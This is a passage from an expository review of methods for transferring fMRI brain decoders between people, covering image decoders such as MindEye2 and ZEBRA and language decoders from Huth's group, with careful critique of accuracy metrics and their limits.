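All the functional methods described so far need two people's responses to the same stimuli. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* (Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement by comparing the visual features decoded from converted scans with the features of the pictures. Suppose Ines looks at a photograph that Jonas has never seen. The laboratory converts her scan into his voxels using a first guess at the conversion weights, then runs his decoder on the result to get a list of visual features. It also computes the features directly from the photograph. It adjusts the weights to bring the two lists closer, and repeats this over many photographs.

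To test this, the researchers showed each person in a pair 600 photographs, from different categories than the other person's. After correction for noise, the correlation between converted and measured responses to new photographs averaged 0.41 for individual voxels across the test photographs and 0.56 for the whole pattern of voxels within a single photograph. Converters trained with the same photographs for both people did about equally well. The method also worked between datasets from different scanners. Two-way identification was less accurate for images reconstructed from converted scans than for images reconstructed with a person's own decoder, so conversion lost some detail.

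A converter trained this way might produce activity that Jonas's decoder can read but that doesn't resemble his own. Wang and colleagues checked for this by applying other decoders to the converted scans, and those decoders could read the scans too.

Many image decoders use an adapter instead of converting one person's scans into another's. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) describes a typical adapter as a matrix for each person that maps their voxels into a shared space and is trained with the rest of the decoder. MindEye2 does this mapping with ridge regression. People don't need to have seen the same pictures, because the training goal is to match a description of whatever picture each person saw. *Duala* (2026) warns that adapters often neglect differences between pictures and can distort categories for new people. *MindAligner* (2025) argues that mapping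 everyone into one space can also give a poor fit, and instead maps a new person's signals onto a known person's, again without shared pictures. Both papers propose competing methods, so neither is a neutral assessment of adapters.

### One description per voxel

Beliy and colleagues, at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, align single voxels rather than whole brains. Their universal encoder predicts a voxel's response to a picture as

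response = f(picture, e),

where e is an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that belongs to that voxel alone, and f is a network shared by all voxels of all people. The network first computes features of each part of the picture, from simple edges to kinds of object. The embedding then determines which parts of the picture and which features count towards the prediction. A voxel that responds to faces in the centre of view should therefore end up with a similar embedding in Ines and in Jonas, wherever it lies in their brains and whatever photographs they saw.

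The embeddings start as random numbers, and training adjusts them together with the network. An encoder trained on all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset made better predictions than encoders trained on each person separately. The gain was about 7% for the first person and 15% for the eighth, whose data were the worst. Because the network handles one voxel at a time, it can also learn from scans with different numbers of voxels, and the researchers combined data from 3-, 4- and 7-tesla scanners.

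Adding a new person meant training only that person's embeddings while the rest of the network stayed frozen. A network pre-trained on six people and then fitted to a seventh person's responses to 100 photographs predicted that person's responses better than a model trained on their responses to 9,000 photographs.

That is a very large saving, but the experiment measured only how well the model predicted responses, not how well it worked for decoding. Gu and colleagues had found that an average of other people's encoding models could be accurate while missing almost everything distinctive about a person. Separate embeddings should help capture such differences, but better predictions alone don't prove that they do.

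### Alignment without knowing what people saw

Connectivity hyperalignment, unlike the methods in the last two sections, doesn't need a record of what Ines was looking at. It describes each location on the cortex by how closely its signal rises and falls with signals elsewhere in the brain, then rotates people's descriptions into a common space. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* used 360 such correlations for each of 59,412 locations, calculated from either task scans or resting scans.

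In the film test described by Haxby and colleagues, this method raised accuracy from 1.0% to 10.4%, not far below the 13.7% of response-based hyperalignment. However, the correlations came from scans of people watching the same film, so the result does not show how well resting scans would work. Haxby and colleagues say researchers had not yet established whether alignment from resting scans holds for a wide range of stimuli and mental processes.

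Marcos-Manchón and colleagues aligned people who had seen entirely different photographs, without using any information about the photographs. Each person saw most photographs more than once, so they trained a separate network for each person to give similar descriptions to repeated viewings of the same photograph. They then grouped each person's descriptions into clusters and matched clusters between people by how close each cluster was to the same person's other clusters. If one cluster in Ines's data is close to a second and far from a third, the method looks for three clusters with the same relations in Jonas's data. The matched clusters give a first rotation, which the method improves by repeatedly pairing each response with its nearest neighbour and recalculating the rotation.

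In the test with 515 photographs, these rotations found the right match 78% of the time. Making the rotations consistent across all eight people raised accuracy to 82%, compared with 88% for rotations fitted to shared photographs. So the relations between responses are similar enough in different people to line up their brains almost as well as shared photographs do. But the method used thousands of photographs per person, most of them repeated, and some of the best fMRI data available. The researchers do not know whether it would work with smaller or noisier datasets.

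### What a new person has to provide

The table shows what Ines would have to do under each method before anyone could use Jonas's decoder, or a shared one, on her.

| Method | What Ines does | Same stimuli as the source people? |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomical alignment | Has a structural scan | No |
| Hyperalignment, shared response model, optimal transport | Watches a film or looks at varied pictures | Yes |
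| Ridge regression between two people's voxels | Looks at pictures | Yes |
| Converter trained on picture features, adapter, voxel embeddings | Looks at pictures known to the laboratory | No |
| Connectivity hyperalignment | Rests, or does almost any task | No |
| Rotation from unpaired responses | Looks at thousands of pictures, most of them repeatedly | No |

Using the same stimuli for both people is easy in Ines's case if the laboratory still has the films that Jonas watched, since it can show her half an hour of them. It is harder when combining existing datasets, because a laboratory can't easily bring hundreds of past volunteers back to watch one film. Methods that don't require shared stimuli can learn from all these people's data together.

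They could also use scans that Ines gave for another purpose. A converter or an adapter would need a record of the pictures she saw, while connectivity hyperalignment could in principle use a resting scan from a hospital. That makes it the least demanding functional method, but it is also one of the least tested. To test it, researchers would have to align new people from resting scans alone and then measure how well a decoder trained on others identifies what the new people see.

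## How much data from a new person does an image decoder need?

An adapter lets a laboratory use a shared image decoder on Ines even if she and the source people have never seen the same picture, but the laboratory has to fit it to her own scans. Pre-training cut the scanning time each new person needs from about 40 hours to one, and some newer decoders need no data from the new person. Accuracy falls with each reduction in data, and how much that matters depends on whether the laboratory wants to know what kind of picture Ines saw or exactly which one.

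### From voxels to a picture

*MindEye2* (Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues, 2024) set the one-hour standard, and many later decoders follow the same steps. While Ines looks at a photograph, the scanner records 13,000 to 18,000 voxels in her visual areas. Software separates her response to this photograph from the overlapping responses to the photographs shown just before and after it, and gives each voxel one number. Ines's adapter, a ridge regression, turns these numbers into a list of 4,096, and everything after the adapter is the same for everyone.

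The shared network converts the 4,096 numbers into an image embedding, the list of numbers that a version of CLIP would compute from the photograph. The embedding has 256 parts of 1,664 numbers each, about 426,000 in total. An image generator then starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using the embedding as a guide to produce a matching picture. In MindEye2, a second generator refines the result using a caption that the decoder also predicted from the scan. Retrieval uses an embedding from a separate branch of the network and needs no generator.

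When the researchers gave the generator a photograph's true embedding, it produced an almost identical picture. Most errors in a reconstruction therefore occur when the decoder estimates the embedding from a noisy scan.

The researchers first train the shared network and the adapters of seven source people, using 30 to 40 hours of scans from each person. They then add an adapter for the new person and train both it and the shared network on that person's scans. "One hour" means one session of the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which a person sees 750 photographs for three seconds each. According to *Duala*, the adapter for one of these people has about 64 million weights, so the penalty on large weights is especially important with only 750 examples.

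### One hour instead of forty

*ZEBRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares decoders by how much data they use from the new person. The table gives its figures for two-way identification, averaged over four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. In this version of the test, CLIP compares the true photograph with the matching reconstruction and with one from another scan. MindTuner is a 2025 successor to MindEye2, and NeuroPictor is an older decoder that the researchers retrained without data from the person they tested it on.

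| Data from the new person | Decoder | Two-way identification (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | MindTuner | 93.8% |
| 40 hours | MindEye2 | 93.0% |
| 1 hour | MindTuner | 83.5% |
| 1 hour | MindEye2 | 79.2% |
| None | ZEBRA | 71.5% |
| None | NeuroPictor | 66.0% |

Scotti and colleagues describe MindEye2's one-hour results as similar in quality to those of a single-person model with 40 times as much data. This is roughly true if that model is the earliest decoder in the comparison, from 2023, which scored 82.1% with 40 hours. But MindEye2 itself makes three times as many errors with one hour as with 40. Decoders that use all the data have also improved since, and *Moving Beyond Diffusion* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) reports 96.4% on the same measure.

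Retrieval shows more clearly how much performance drops with less scanning. Given a scan and 300 candidate photographs, MindEye2 picked the right photograph 98.3% of the time with 40 hours of data and 57.4% with one hour, where chance was 0.3%. The one-hour model scored 79.0% on the reverse task, finding the right scan for a given photograph. Later papers often report that figure as its score for picking the photograph. Scotti and colleagues had swapped the two labels in earlier versions of their paper and have since corrected them.

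With one hour of data, accuracy also varied widely between people. MindEye2 found the right photograph 78% and 67% of the time for two of the four people, but only 47% and 38% for the other two. With 40 hours, it scored above 96% for all four. This fits the toy model, in which people with noisier signals need more scanning. All four belong to a group that Allen and colleagues selected partly for signal quality, so the decoder might do worse on an ordinary volunteer than on any of them.

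Two features of the test make one hour of training data look slightly better than it would be in practice. The researchers averaged the test scans over three viewings of each photograph, which reduces noise. They also put each voxel's signal on a common scale using all of the person's training sessions, including those excluded from the one-hour model's training data.

### What the source people contribute

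Scotti and colleagues trained MindEye2 on different amounts of one person's data, with and without pre-training. Pre-training helped noticeably with one hour of data, and the benefit shrank with more. With all 40 hours, the pre-trained decoder scored 93.6% on two-way identification and the one trained from scratch scored 92.6%. With only 10 or 30 minutes, training from scratch was unstable, and the decoder seems to have produced similar nonsense images whatever the person had seen.

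The number of source people hardly mattered. After fine-tuning on an hour of data from the same new person, two-way identification was 80.8% with seven source people, 83.5% with three and 82.7% with one. The single source person was the one whose own decoder worked best, so a randomly chosen one might have been less useful. The result still supports the idea that pre-training mainly teaches the network to turn brain activity into an image embedding, which it can learn from one person with 40 hours of good scans.

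If so, the laboratory may do better by keeping most of the network fixed. MindEye2 adjusts about 2.2 billion weights during fine-tuning. MindTuner freezes most of the shared network and trains only small additions to it and the new adapter, about 77 million weights in total. *Duala*'s decoder trains about 69 million.

*Duala* also addresses a side effect of fine-tuning. In MindEye2, responses to different kinds of picture form clearly separate groups for the source people, but the groups blur for a new person with one hour of data. To prevent this, *Duala* trains the decoder to give more similar descriptions to two pictures of dogs than to a picture of a dog and one of a giraffe. It also requires the similarities between categories to match those in the source people, so if buses and clocks are far apart for them, they should be far apart for Ines too. Finally, it alters her data slightly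 to imitate differences between people, so that the decoder doesn't depend too closely on her few examples.

With one hour of data, this decoder scored 83.5% on two-way identification, the same as MindTuner. Its retrieval results are better but harder to interpret, because the paper lists MindEye2's scores under the old, swapped labels and may have swapped its own. It picked the right photograph from a scan either 81.1% or 84.5% of the time, depending on whether its labels are swapped, compared with 57.4% for MindEye2.

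Most of this improvement seems to come from training fewer weights. If the labels are swapped, MindEye2 found the right photograph for the first person 77.6% of the time. MindTuner's fine-tuning method raised this to 89.9%, and all of *Duala*'s additions together raised it to 91.2%.

Beliy and colleagues, whose voxel embeddings reduced the data needed to predict brain responses, also built an image decoder called Brain-IT. *BrainExplore* (2025) lists it as a paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. In *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, Iyer, Tu and colleagues (2026) credit the group with better transfer when data are limited and suggest that its design could replace MindEye2 in their work.

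### Decoding with no data from the new person

ZEBRA takes everyone's brain activity as flat maps of the same size and uses one shared network from the start, without adapters. The network has to filter out whatever is peculiar to each brain, and Wang and colleagues use adversarial training to achieve this.

The network turns each map into a set of features and splits them into a shared part and a personal remainder. A second network, the discriminator, learns to identify the source person from the shared part alone, while the main network learns to make the discriminator fail. After training, the shared part should contain little that distinguishes one source person from another. A classifier also learns to identify the person from the remainder, so that personal features collect there, and similar adversarial training is meant to keep the picture's content out of the remainder.

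The main network could win this contest by discarding all information, including what the picture shows. To prevent that, training also requires its features to be good enough to rebuild the original scan and to predict the photograph's category, caption and embedding. For one test person, the full set of measures raised two-way identification accuracy from 63.2% to 72.3%. Features from different source people formed separate clusters in the remainder but were thoroughly mixed in the shared part.

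A discriminator only learns to recognise the people it trains on, so fooling it for seven people does not guarantee that an eighth person's shared features will look like theirs. Training on more source people should make a match more likely. ZEBRA's score on the same test person rose from 63.7% with four source people to 67.2% with five, 69.6% with six and 72.3% with seven. Each source person also added tens of thousands of scans, so some of the gain may come from the amount of data.

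Adding more source people did not improve MindEye2, but that decoder was also trained on an hour of the new person's scans. Without such data, a decoder must be trained on people whose brains vary enough for it to work on someone new.

Huo and colleagues also separate information about the picture from information about the person, but with data from far more people. They first trained a network to compress maps of brain activity into a short code, using resting scans from more than 40,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health study. A second network splits the code into one part for the picture and another for anything else that varied from trial to trial. This network also receives labels for the person and the dataset, so neither part has to contain that information. A third network recombines the parts to rebuild the code.

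To keep the parts separate, the researchers swap them between people. Suppose Jonas and another source person saw the same photograph. The researchers combine the picture part of Jonas's scan with the other person's label and the remaining part of that person's scan, and train the networks to rebuild the other person's scan. The networks can do this only if the picture part contains what the two responses have in common.

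Ines has no label of her own, so the decoder uses a neutral placeholder, which replaced 5% of the labels during training. It makes a first estimate of the picture part of her scan. It then generates the code that each source person might have produced for the same picture, extracts the picture part from each code, and averages the results. An image generator draws a picture from the average.

The combined data came from 219 people in four datasets, with 13 people held out for testing. Two-way identification with CLIP features was 77.5% for the held-out person from the Natural Scenes Dataset and 77.0% for ten people from the Human Connectome Project's film scans, but 68.3% and 61.8% for single people from two other photograph datasets, BOLD5000 and the Natural Object Dataset. The average over the four datasets was 71.2%. Older decoders retrained on the same data averaged 57 to 61%, but this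 comparison puts MindEye2 at a disadvantage because it was run without its adapters.

The film score has the same weakness as Kong and colleagues' result with these scans, because the source people had watched the same films. The score for the Natural Scenes Dataset is stronger evidence, because the researchers kept all responses to its test photographs out of training.

Several research groups have tested decoders on this person, so their scores can be roughly compared. Without any of the person's data, ZEBRA scored 72.3% and Huo and colleagues' decoder scored 77.5%. With one hour of data, MindEye2 scored 80.8% and *Duala*'s decoder scored 85.1%. With 40 hours, MindEye2 scored 93.6%. The best decoder that needs no data from the new person therefore scores close to what was possible with one hour of data in 2024. However, this person had the best one-hour retrieval score of the four people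 in MindEye2's tests, so other people may be harder to decode.

Neither study tested retrieval, so the scores do not show whether the decoders can tell one photograph from another of the same kind. Wang and colleagues say that ZEBRA is weakest at recovering the meaning of a picture, and that it struggles with fine distinctions and rare objects.

### An ordinary scanner, in real time

Nearly all these results come from a 7-tesla scanner and analyses that can take a day. Iyer and colleagues tested whether a simplified MindEye2 would work on a 3-tesla scanner, which is available at tens of thousands of hospitals and universities. They also tested whether it could be fast enough to show the result while the person is still being scanned. They pre-trained it on seven people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. One of the researchers, aged 23, then spent about an hour in the 3-tesla scanner to provide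 fine-tuning data and returned for a test session.

The decoder had to pick which of 50 photographs the participant was looking at, so guessing would be right 2% of the time. The researchers ran a live session, but the scores below come from later simulations in which they applied each version of the analysis to the recorded data.

| Analysis | Time from seeing the photograph to the result | Right photograph out of 50 | Two-way identification |
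|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, average of three viewings | About a day | 90% | 75.4% |
| Offline, one viewing | About a day | 76% | 72.1% |
| At the end of each run | 2.7 minutes | 66% | 65.0% |
| Slow real-time | 36 seconds | 58% | 63.7% |
| Fast real-time | 14.5 seconds | 36% | 62.9% |

The fast version is less accurate because the blood response is slow. The fast version waits about eight seconds for the response to approach its peak, and by then the person has already seen the next photograph. The slower versions also use the signal recorded afterwards, which helps to separate the overlapping responses. Computing speed matters less, since generating the image takes under five seconds and retrieval takes half a second.

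Each percentage is based on 50 photographs, so the difference between 76% and 66% is only five photographs. The percentages all come from one person, who was an author of the study and presumably a very cooperative volunteer. The result shows that decoding individual photographs doesn't require a rare scanner, but it doesn't show how well the decoding would work on most people.

Pre-training helped but was not essential. In the fast version, two-way identification accuracy using features from the fifth layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, was 75.6% with pre-training and 63.9% without it. Random photographs scored 51.0%. Pre-training on seven other people nearly doubled the margin above chance, even though their scans came from a different type of scanner. Another session of the person's own data improved the results further.

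### Convincing pictures from little information

An image generator can draw a believable picture from very little information. To test what different brain areas respond to, Scotti and colleagues gave MindEye2 invented brain activity in which every voxel in the areas for faces was set to one and every other voxel to zero. The decoder produced human faces. When they did the same with the areas for places, it produced mostly rooms. Nobody had seen these faces or rooms, and the input specified only which areas were active.

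A picture can also look better while being less accurate. When Iyer and colleagues tried their decoder with a shorter embedding and a different generator, the pictures were clearer and more natural but matched the photographs less well, and offline retrieval fell from 76% to 10%. In MindEye2, human judges found the pictures more like the originals after the clean-up step in 72% of comparisons, but two-way identification with CLIP features fell slightly, from 94.5% to 93.0%.

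Some standard scores are poor at detecting this problem, especially the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of light and dark. Scotti and colleagues found that SSIM gave good scores to the nonsense pictures from decoders trained from scratch on 10 or 30 minutes of data. In the real-time study, the fast decoder had a higher SSIM without pre-training (0.401) than with it (0.350), although pre-training improved the match in pixels and visual features. Wang and colleagues' claim that ZEBRA is comparable to fully trained decoders on several measures is weak because it relies on SSIM.

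Two-way identification is more informative, but a decoder can do well on it by recognizing only the general kind of picture. A decoder that could tell only which of 20 equally common kinds of picture Ines saw would score 97.5%, higher than any score in the table of decoders by hours of data. A wrong candidate chosen at random would belong to a different kind 95% of the time, and the decoder would always reject it. In the other 5% of comparisons, it would guess and be right half the time. With 300 candidates, 15 would be of the right kind, so it would find the exact photograph only about 7% of the time.

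Retrieval therefore withstands the criticism best. It uses no generator, and MindEye2's 57.4% with one hour of data would be very hard to reach by recognising only the kind of picture. The full test set of 1,000 pictures includes 14 photographs of zebras, for example, so a random 300 would contain about four. But retrieval shows only that the scan contains information about the particular photograph. That information may not appear in the reconstruction, which comes from a different branch of the network.

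When Scotti and colleagues showed 58 human judges a photograph with two reconstructions from the 40-hour decoder, the judges chose the matching reconstruction 97.8% of the time. The other reconstruction usually showed a different kind of scene, so this test has the same weakness as two-way identification.

With one hour of data, the judges preferred MindEye2's pictures to those of Brain Diffuser, an older decoder that learns from one person alone, in only 53% of trials. When both decoders failed, people often preferred Brain Diffuser's distorted shapes, which kept some features of the original, to MindEye2's clear picture of the wrong thing. For human viewers, pre-training on seven people therefore brought much less benefit than the automatic scores suggest.

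### Familiar kinds of picture

Another criticism is that the test pictures resemble the training pictures. The photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset all come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so a decoder tested on a picture of a zebra has usually had many other zebra pictures in its training data. It may only have to recognise a familiar kind of scene, while the generator fills in the rest.

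Iyer and colleagues largely accept this criticism and refer readers to *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, by Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, for a detailed version. Iyer's team expects accuracy to depend on how closely the new pictures resemble the training pictures, and on whether the person does the same task and sees each picture for the same length of time as in training. Scotti and colleagues say that MindEye2 has worked only on natural scenes like those in COCO, and would probably need more data or a specialised generator for other kinds of picture.

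Retrieval tests are less useful for showing whether a decoder works on new kinds of picture than for detecting a generator that adds its own detail. A decoder can distinguish four photographs of zebras and still fail on a page of handwriting or a medical image, because it has never learned which patterns of brain activity go with such pictures. To show that it can read visual experience in general, researchers would have to test it on kinds of picture absent from its training data.

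Sometimes the training and test data overlap more directly. Huo and colleagues found that some photographs in BOLD5000 were also in the test set of the Natural Scenes Dataset, and removed them from training. In the real-time study, the source people had seen test photographs in between training photographs, so the slow response to a test photograph could have leaked into the training data. Iyer and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because the decoder never received the embeddings of the test photographs and the new person was tested in a separate session.

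### Seen and imagined pictures

All the scores above are for pictures that people were looking at. Reading a picture that Ines only imagines would be a much greater intrusion, and a decoder that works on what she sees will not necessarily work on what she imagines. In 2024, Scotti and colleagues described reading mental images as a possible future use of decoders trained on seen pictures. The earlier imagery studies they cite had narrower aims, such as decoding a remembered scene, the category of an imagined object or the shape of an imagined letter.

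Research has since moved towards reconstruction. Iyer and colleagues cite *NSD-Imagery* (Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues, 2025) as an example of work that reconstructs what people imagine. NSD-Imagery is a public dataset for testing decoders of seen pictures on imagined ones. Iyer and colleagues also warn that decoders are still far from showing how a person subjectively interprets even a picture they are looking at.

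Reconstructions of imagined pictures are also harder to score. If researchers ask Ines to imagine a photograph she has memorised, they can compare the reconstruction with that photograph, but they have to trust that she pictured it accurately. If she imagines whatever she likes, they have no original to compare it with.

Scotti and colleagues suggest using an encoding model to predict the brain activity that the reconstruction would evoke, then comparing the prediction with the actual scan. This test doesn't require the original picture, but it isn't very sensitive. For seen pictures, the correlation between predicted and actual activity fell only from 0.373 with 40 hours of data to 0.348 with one hour, while retrieval fell from 98.3% to 57.4%. A reconstruction could therefore score well and still miss most of what made Ines's imagined picture different from similar ones.

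## Can a language decoder built on other people work on a new person?

A decoder trained on other people can recover the rough meaning of a story that a new person is listening to, if the new person first spends about an hour in the scanner so that researchers can align their brain activity with that of the original group. Most of the evidence comes from Alexander Huth's group at the University of Texas at Austin, which initially found that decoders worked poorly when trained on other people's scans instead of the person's own.

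### How the Texas decoder works

People say two or three words a second. Because the blood response is slow, each fMRI image mixes traces of about 30 words, and a decoder cannot identify them one at a time.

The Texas decoder tries out possible texts instead. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, describe how it combines two models. A language model proposes word sequences that make sense in English, and an encoding model predicts the brain activity that each sequence would evoke. The decoder keeps the sequences whose predictions best fit the recording, extends each with several likely next words, and compares again. Bayes' rule gives the way to weigh the two models:

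P(words | scan) ∝ P(scan | words) × P(words).

Suppose the decoder has reached "I missed the", and the language model gives "point" a probability of 30%, "bus" 20% and "train" 15%. The encoding model predicts almost the same activity for "bus" and "train", and the recording is ten times as likely under either of them as under "point". Multiplying gives relative scores of 3 for "point", 20 for "bus" and 15 for "train". The scan data move "point" from first place to last, but "bus" is ahead of "train" only because the language model gave it a higher probability, so the decoder would still rank "bus" first if Ines had heard "train".

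NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* describes the three original decoders, each trained on one person who had listened to 16 hours of stories. On new stories, the decoders got some words and phrases right but more often produced different words with a similar meaning. Tang and colleagues also report that the decoders recovered the meaning of imagined speech and of silent videos. When several speakers talked at once, the decoders reconstructed the speech the listener was attending to.

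Tang and colleagues then trained decoders on other people's scans, and these did substantially worse than decoders trained on the person's own scans. They took this as a sign that nobody could train a decoder for a person without that person's cooperation. But they might not have matched the brains as well as they could have.

### Seventy minutes instead of ten hours

Tang and Huth (2024), two members of the group, later improved the matching in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*. They recorded three people during ten hours of stories and decoded each one using the other two as source people. They fitted converters, which translate one person's scans into another's, on both people's responses to the same stories or silent films.

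To decode a new story, the researchers converted the target person's scans into the voxels of each of two source people and applied decoders trained on those people. They combined the predictions to reduce the effect of either source person's peculiarities. The scans came from a single hearing of the story, whereas many image decoders score higher because their scans are averaged over repeats.

The researchers compared the decoded text with the real story using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, so a paraphrase can score well. The table shows how many standard deviations above chance each decoder scored.

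| Decoder | Scans from the target person | Score above chance | Share of the individual decoder's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 10 hours of stories | 15.3 | 100% |
| Transferred, aligned with stories | 70 minutes of stories | 9.2 | 60% |
| Transferred, aligned with films | 70 minutes of silent films | 8.3 | 54% |

With about an eighth of the scanning, the transferred decoders kept more than half of the margin above chance. These scores measure how clearly the text beats chance, not how many words were right. *Current Biology* published a journal version of the work in February 2025. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* described the transferred decoders as only slightly less accurate, but the 2024 scores show a larger loss.

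Tang and Huth also compared transferred and individual decoders given equal amounts of data from the target person. The transferred decoders did better with both stories (about 8 to 128 minutes) and silent films (8 to 64 minutes). An individual language decoder can hardly learn from a silent film because there are no words to pair with the scans, so Tang and Huth transcribed the films' audio descriptions to supply some. A converter needs no description, which helps when the target person cannot follow speech.

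Each of the three people also served as a source for the other two, so each "new" person had already spent more than ten hours in the scanner. Somebody on a first visit might move more or lose track of the story. Individual training can also achieve a higher score than the individual decoder's. In *Cephalonauts One*, Collas, Jalouzot and colleagues (2026) recorded three people listening to podcasts for 30 hours each. Their decoder kept getting better at matching scans to the right audio segment as they added data from the same person.

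### Why silent films are enough

A converter only has to learn which of Ines's voxels rise and fall with each of Jonas's, and it never processes words. Suppose one of Jonas's voxels responds to the idea of eating, whether he sees a meal or hears about one. When he and Ines watch a film in which somebody cooks dinner, some combination of her voxels will rise and fall with that voxel, and regression can find that combination.

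If her voxels also respond to eating in both forms, the same combination will become active when she later hears a story about a restaurant. The converter turns this into a response in Jonas's voxel, which makes his decoder, trained on stories, assign a higher likelihood to words about food.

Huth says in Airhart (2025), *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, that "what we're decoding isn't actually language". On this view, the decoder picks up a level of meaning that stories and films share. Yukiyasu Kamitani of Kyoto University, who was not involved in the work, drew a similar conclusion in Live Science.

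The overlap is incomplete. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* notes that a single brain region can mix signals specific to pictures or words with signals common to both. In the earlier studies it reviews, decoders always did worse on a form they had not been trained on. Tang and Huth's method depends less on the overlap, because they trained and tested their decoders on stories and used films only for the alignment. This may explain why using films lowered accuracy so little.

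A film can also align responses only for the ideas it contains. An hour of cartoons will show plenty of chasing, falling and affection, but probably little like a conversation about a mortgage. Specially made films might cover more ideas in the same time. Tang and Huth raise the privacy concern that volunteers may not realise scans of them watching cartoons can help to decode stories.

### What the text gets right and wrong

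Live Science gives an example from a decoder aligned with films. In the test story, the narrator says she is a waitress at an ice cream parlour and knows this is not where she wants to be. The decoder produced "I was at a job I thought was boring", followed by a sentence about having to take orders and not liking them.

This recovers the job and the dissatisfaction, and possibly the waitressing, although the orders could be a boss's rather than customers'. It misses the ice cream parlour and the narrator's uncertainty about what she would rather do. It also adds that she "worked on them every day", which matches nothing in the original. The natural style comes from the language model, and even the "I" is weak evidence, because the group trained its decoders on autobiographical stories.

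The difference between meaning and wording also appears in another group's scores. *A Pre-trained Framework for Multilingual Brain Decoding Using Non-invasive Recordings* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2025) decoded stories in English, Chinese, French and Dutch from several kinds of brain recording. The median word error rate was about 80%, or about four corrections for every five words of the original. The median score for similarity of meaning was above 0.70 in both datasets that included fMRI. Even unrelated sentences usually score above zero on such measures, so 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds.

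*Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) concluded that current language decoders model syntax better than meaning, and that sentences with complex syntax or rich content are harder to decode. These conclusions may not apply to the Texas decoder, because the study used a different kind of decoder.

Retrieval results suggest that scans contain more detail than the generated text does. In *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity*, a decoder chose which of a story's 250 sentences a person was hearing. It was right 42.0% of the time when the researchers trained it on three people together, each with their own adapter, and 37.2% when they trained it on each person separately. Chance was 0.4%. However, sentences from one story often differ in topic, so a decoder can tell many of them apart without decoding their exact words.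 The participants also heard the test story ten times, and none was new to the decoder.

### Transferring a map of meaning

Huth's group later used the same idea to transfer encoding models, which show what each part of a person's brain responds to. In *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, Tang and Huth (2026) worked with four people, again treating each in turn as the target and the others as source people. This time the converter ran in the opposite direction, predicting the target person's voxels from the source people's.

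Let F be the features of five hours of stories, such as numbers that capture the meaning of each word, and R the source people's responses to those stories. Let r and g be the responses of the source people and of Ines to a short set of shared stories. If the sign ⁺ stands for the calculation that ridge regression performs, the source people's encoding model is F⁺R and the converter is C = r⁺g. The model for Ines is their product:

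F⁺RC = F⁺(RC).

The part in brackets estimates how Ines would have responded to all five hours of stories, although she heard only a small part of them. The laboratory can therefore fit her encoding model almost as if she had heard them all, with errors wherever the converter is wrong.

With 24 minutes of stories from the target person, the transferred model reproduced most of the detail in a map made from five hours of that person's own scans. An individual model trained on the same 24 minutes separated concrete from abstract concepts but blurred finer distinctions. For example, it labelled some areas "social" that the five-hour map divided among social, mental, violent and person-related concepts.

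To measure the match, Tang and Huth used each model to predict how strongly every voxel would respond to each of 10,470 words. For each voxel, they then compared the 20 words with the strongest predicted responses with the top 20 from the five-hour model. More than 10% of the words were the same, compared with 0.19% by chance. That is only about two words in 20, but the measure counts only exact matches, so "aunt" in one list and "uncle" in the other would not count. The transferred models remained better than individual ones even with more than three hours of stories from the target person, though their lead shrank.

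Twenty minutes of silent film also gave a fairly detailed map, with most of the errors in the visual and auditory areas. Models of how the brain responds to speech sounds and to the mouth movements that produce them also transferred, so transfer is not limited to meaning. The loss of exact wording probably comes more from the slow blood response than from differences between people, since decoders trained on one person lose it too.

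A converter fits each of Ines's voxels separately, so it can work wherever her brain represents a concept. But it describes each voxel as a weighted sum of the source people's voxels, so it cannot capture a response that none of them has. Four healthy adults aged 22 to 38 provide a narrow range of responses, and Tang and Huth recommend using a larger and more varied group before applying the method to new populations.

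### Other ways to share language data

A few decoders need no scans from the new person, but they attempt simpler tasks or produce less informative results. In *Brain2Word*, Affolter, Egressy and colleagues (2020) trained a network to identify single words from a fixed vocabulary. For people not in its training data, the network ranked the right word first 5.22% of the time and in the top five 13.59% of the time. This was better than the other methods they tried, but too inaccurate to transcribe a story.

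Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MindLLM*, connected a language model to a network that accepts scans with different numbers of voxels, so the same model can be used for everyone. They report a 16.4% improvement over earlier methods on people the model had not been trained on. That figure is relative and does not show how accurate the model's text was.

Other people's data can also help a decoder trained for one person when that person has too little data. Guo and colleagues found that one decoder shared by five people did worse than a separate decoder for each person, but that making the five people's data more alike nearly closed the gap. When they removed 60% of each person's training data in another test, the decoder for English listeners reached 89% of its full-data score for similarity in meaning. Adding data from other English listeners raised this to 97%, and adding data from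 Chinese and French listeners instead raised it to 93%. Since the Chinese and French listeners heard different words, the improvement from their data fits the idea that the useful signal is partly about meaning.

The test still used some of each person's own scans, so it does not show that the decoder transfers to a new person. Removing most of the training data lowered the score by only about a tenth, which suggests that the score is not very sensitive to decoding quality. Pooling also does not always help. With eight people and 13.5 hours of scans from each, *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* found that collecting many hours per person was more effective than combining data across people.

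### People with aphasia

Transfer could be most useful to people with aphasia, a disorder that impairs speaking and often understanding, usually after a stroke. Many report that they know what they want to say but cannot find the words. A decoder that works from meaning might help, but someone who struggles to follow speech cannot provide 16 hours of useful responses to stories. Silent films avoid this problem because watching them does not require understanding speech.

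The group first tested the idea on healthy volunteers. According to Airhart, the researchers simulated the brain damage seen in aphasia when they analyzed the data, and could still decode the story. The decoder therefore doesn't depend entirely on the areas that a stroke destroys, but a test on healthy people can't establish whether the surviving areas still work normally in a real patient.

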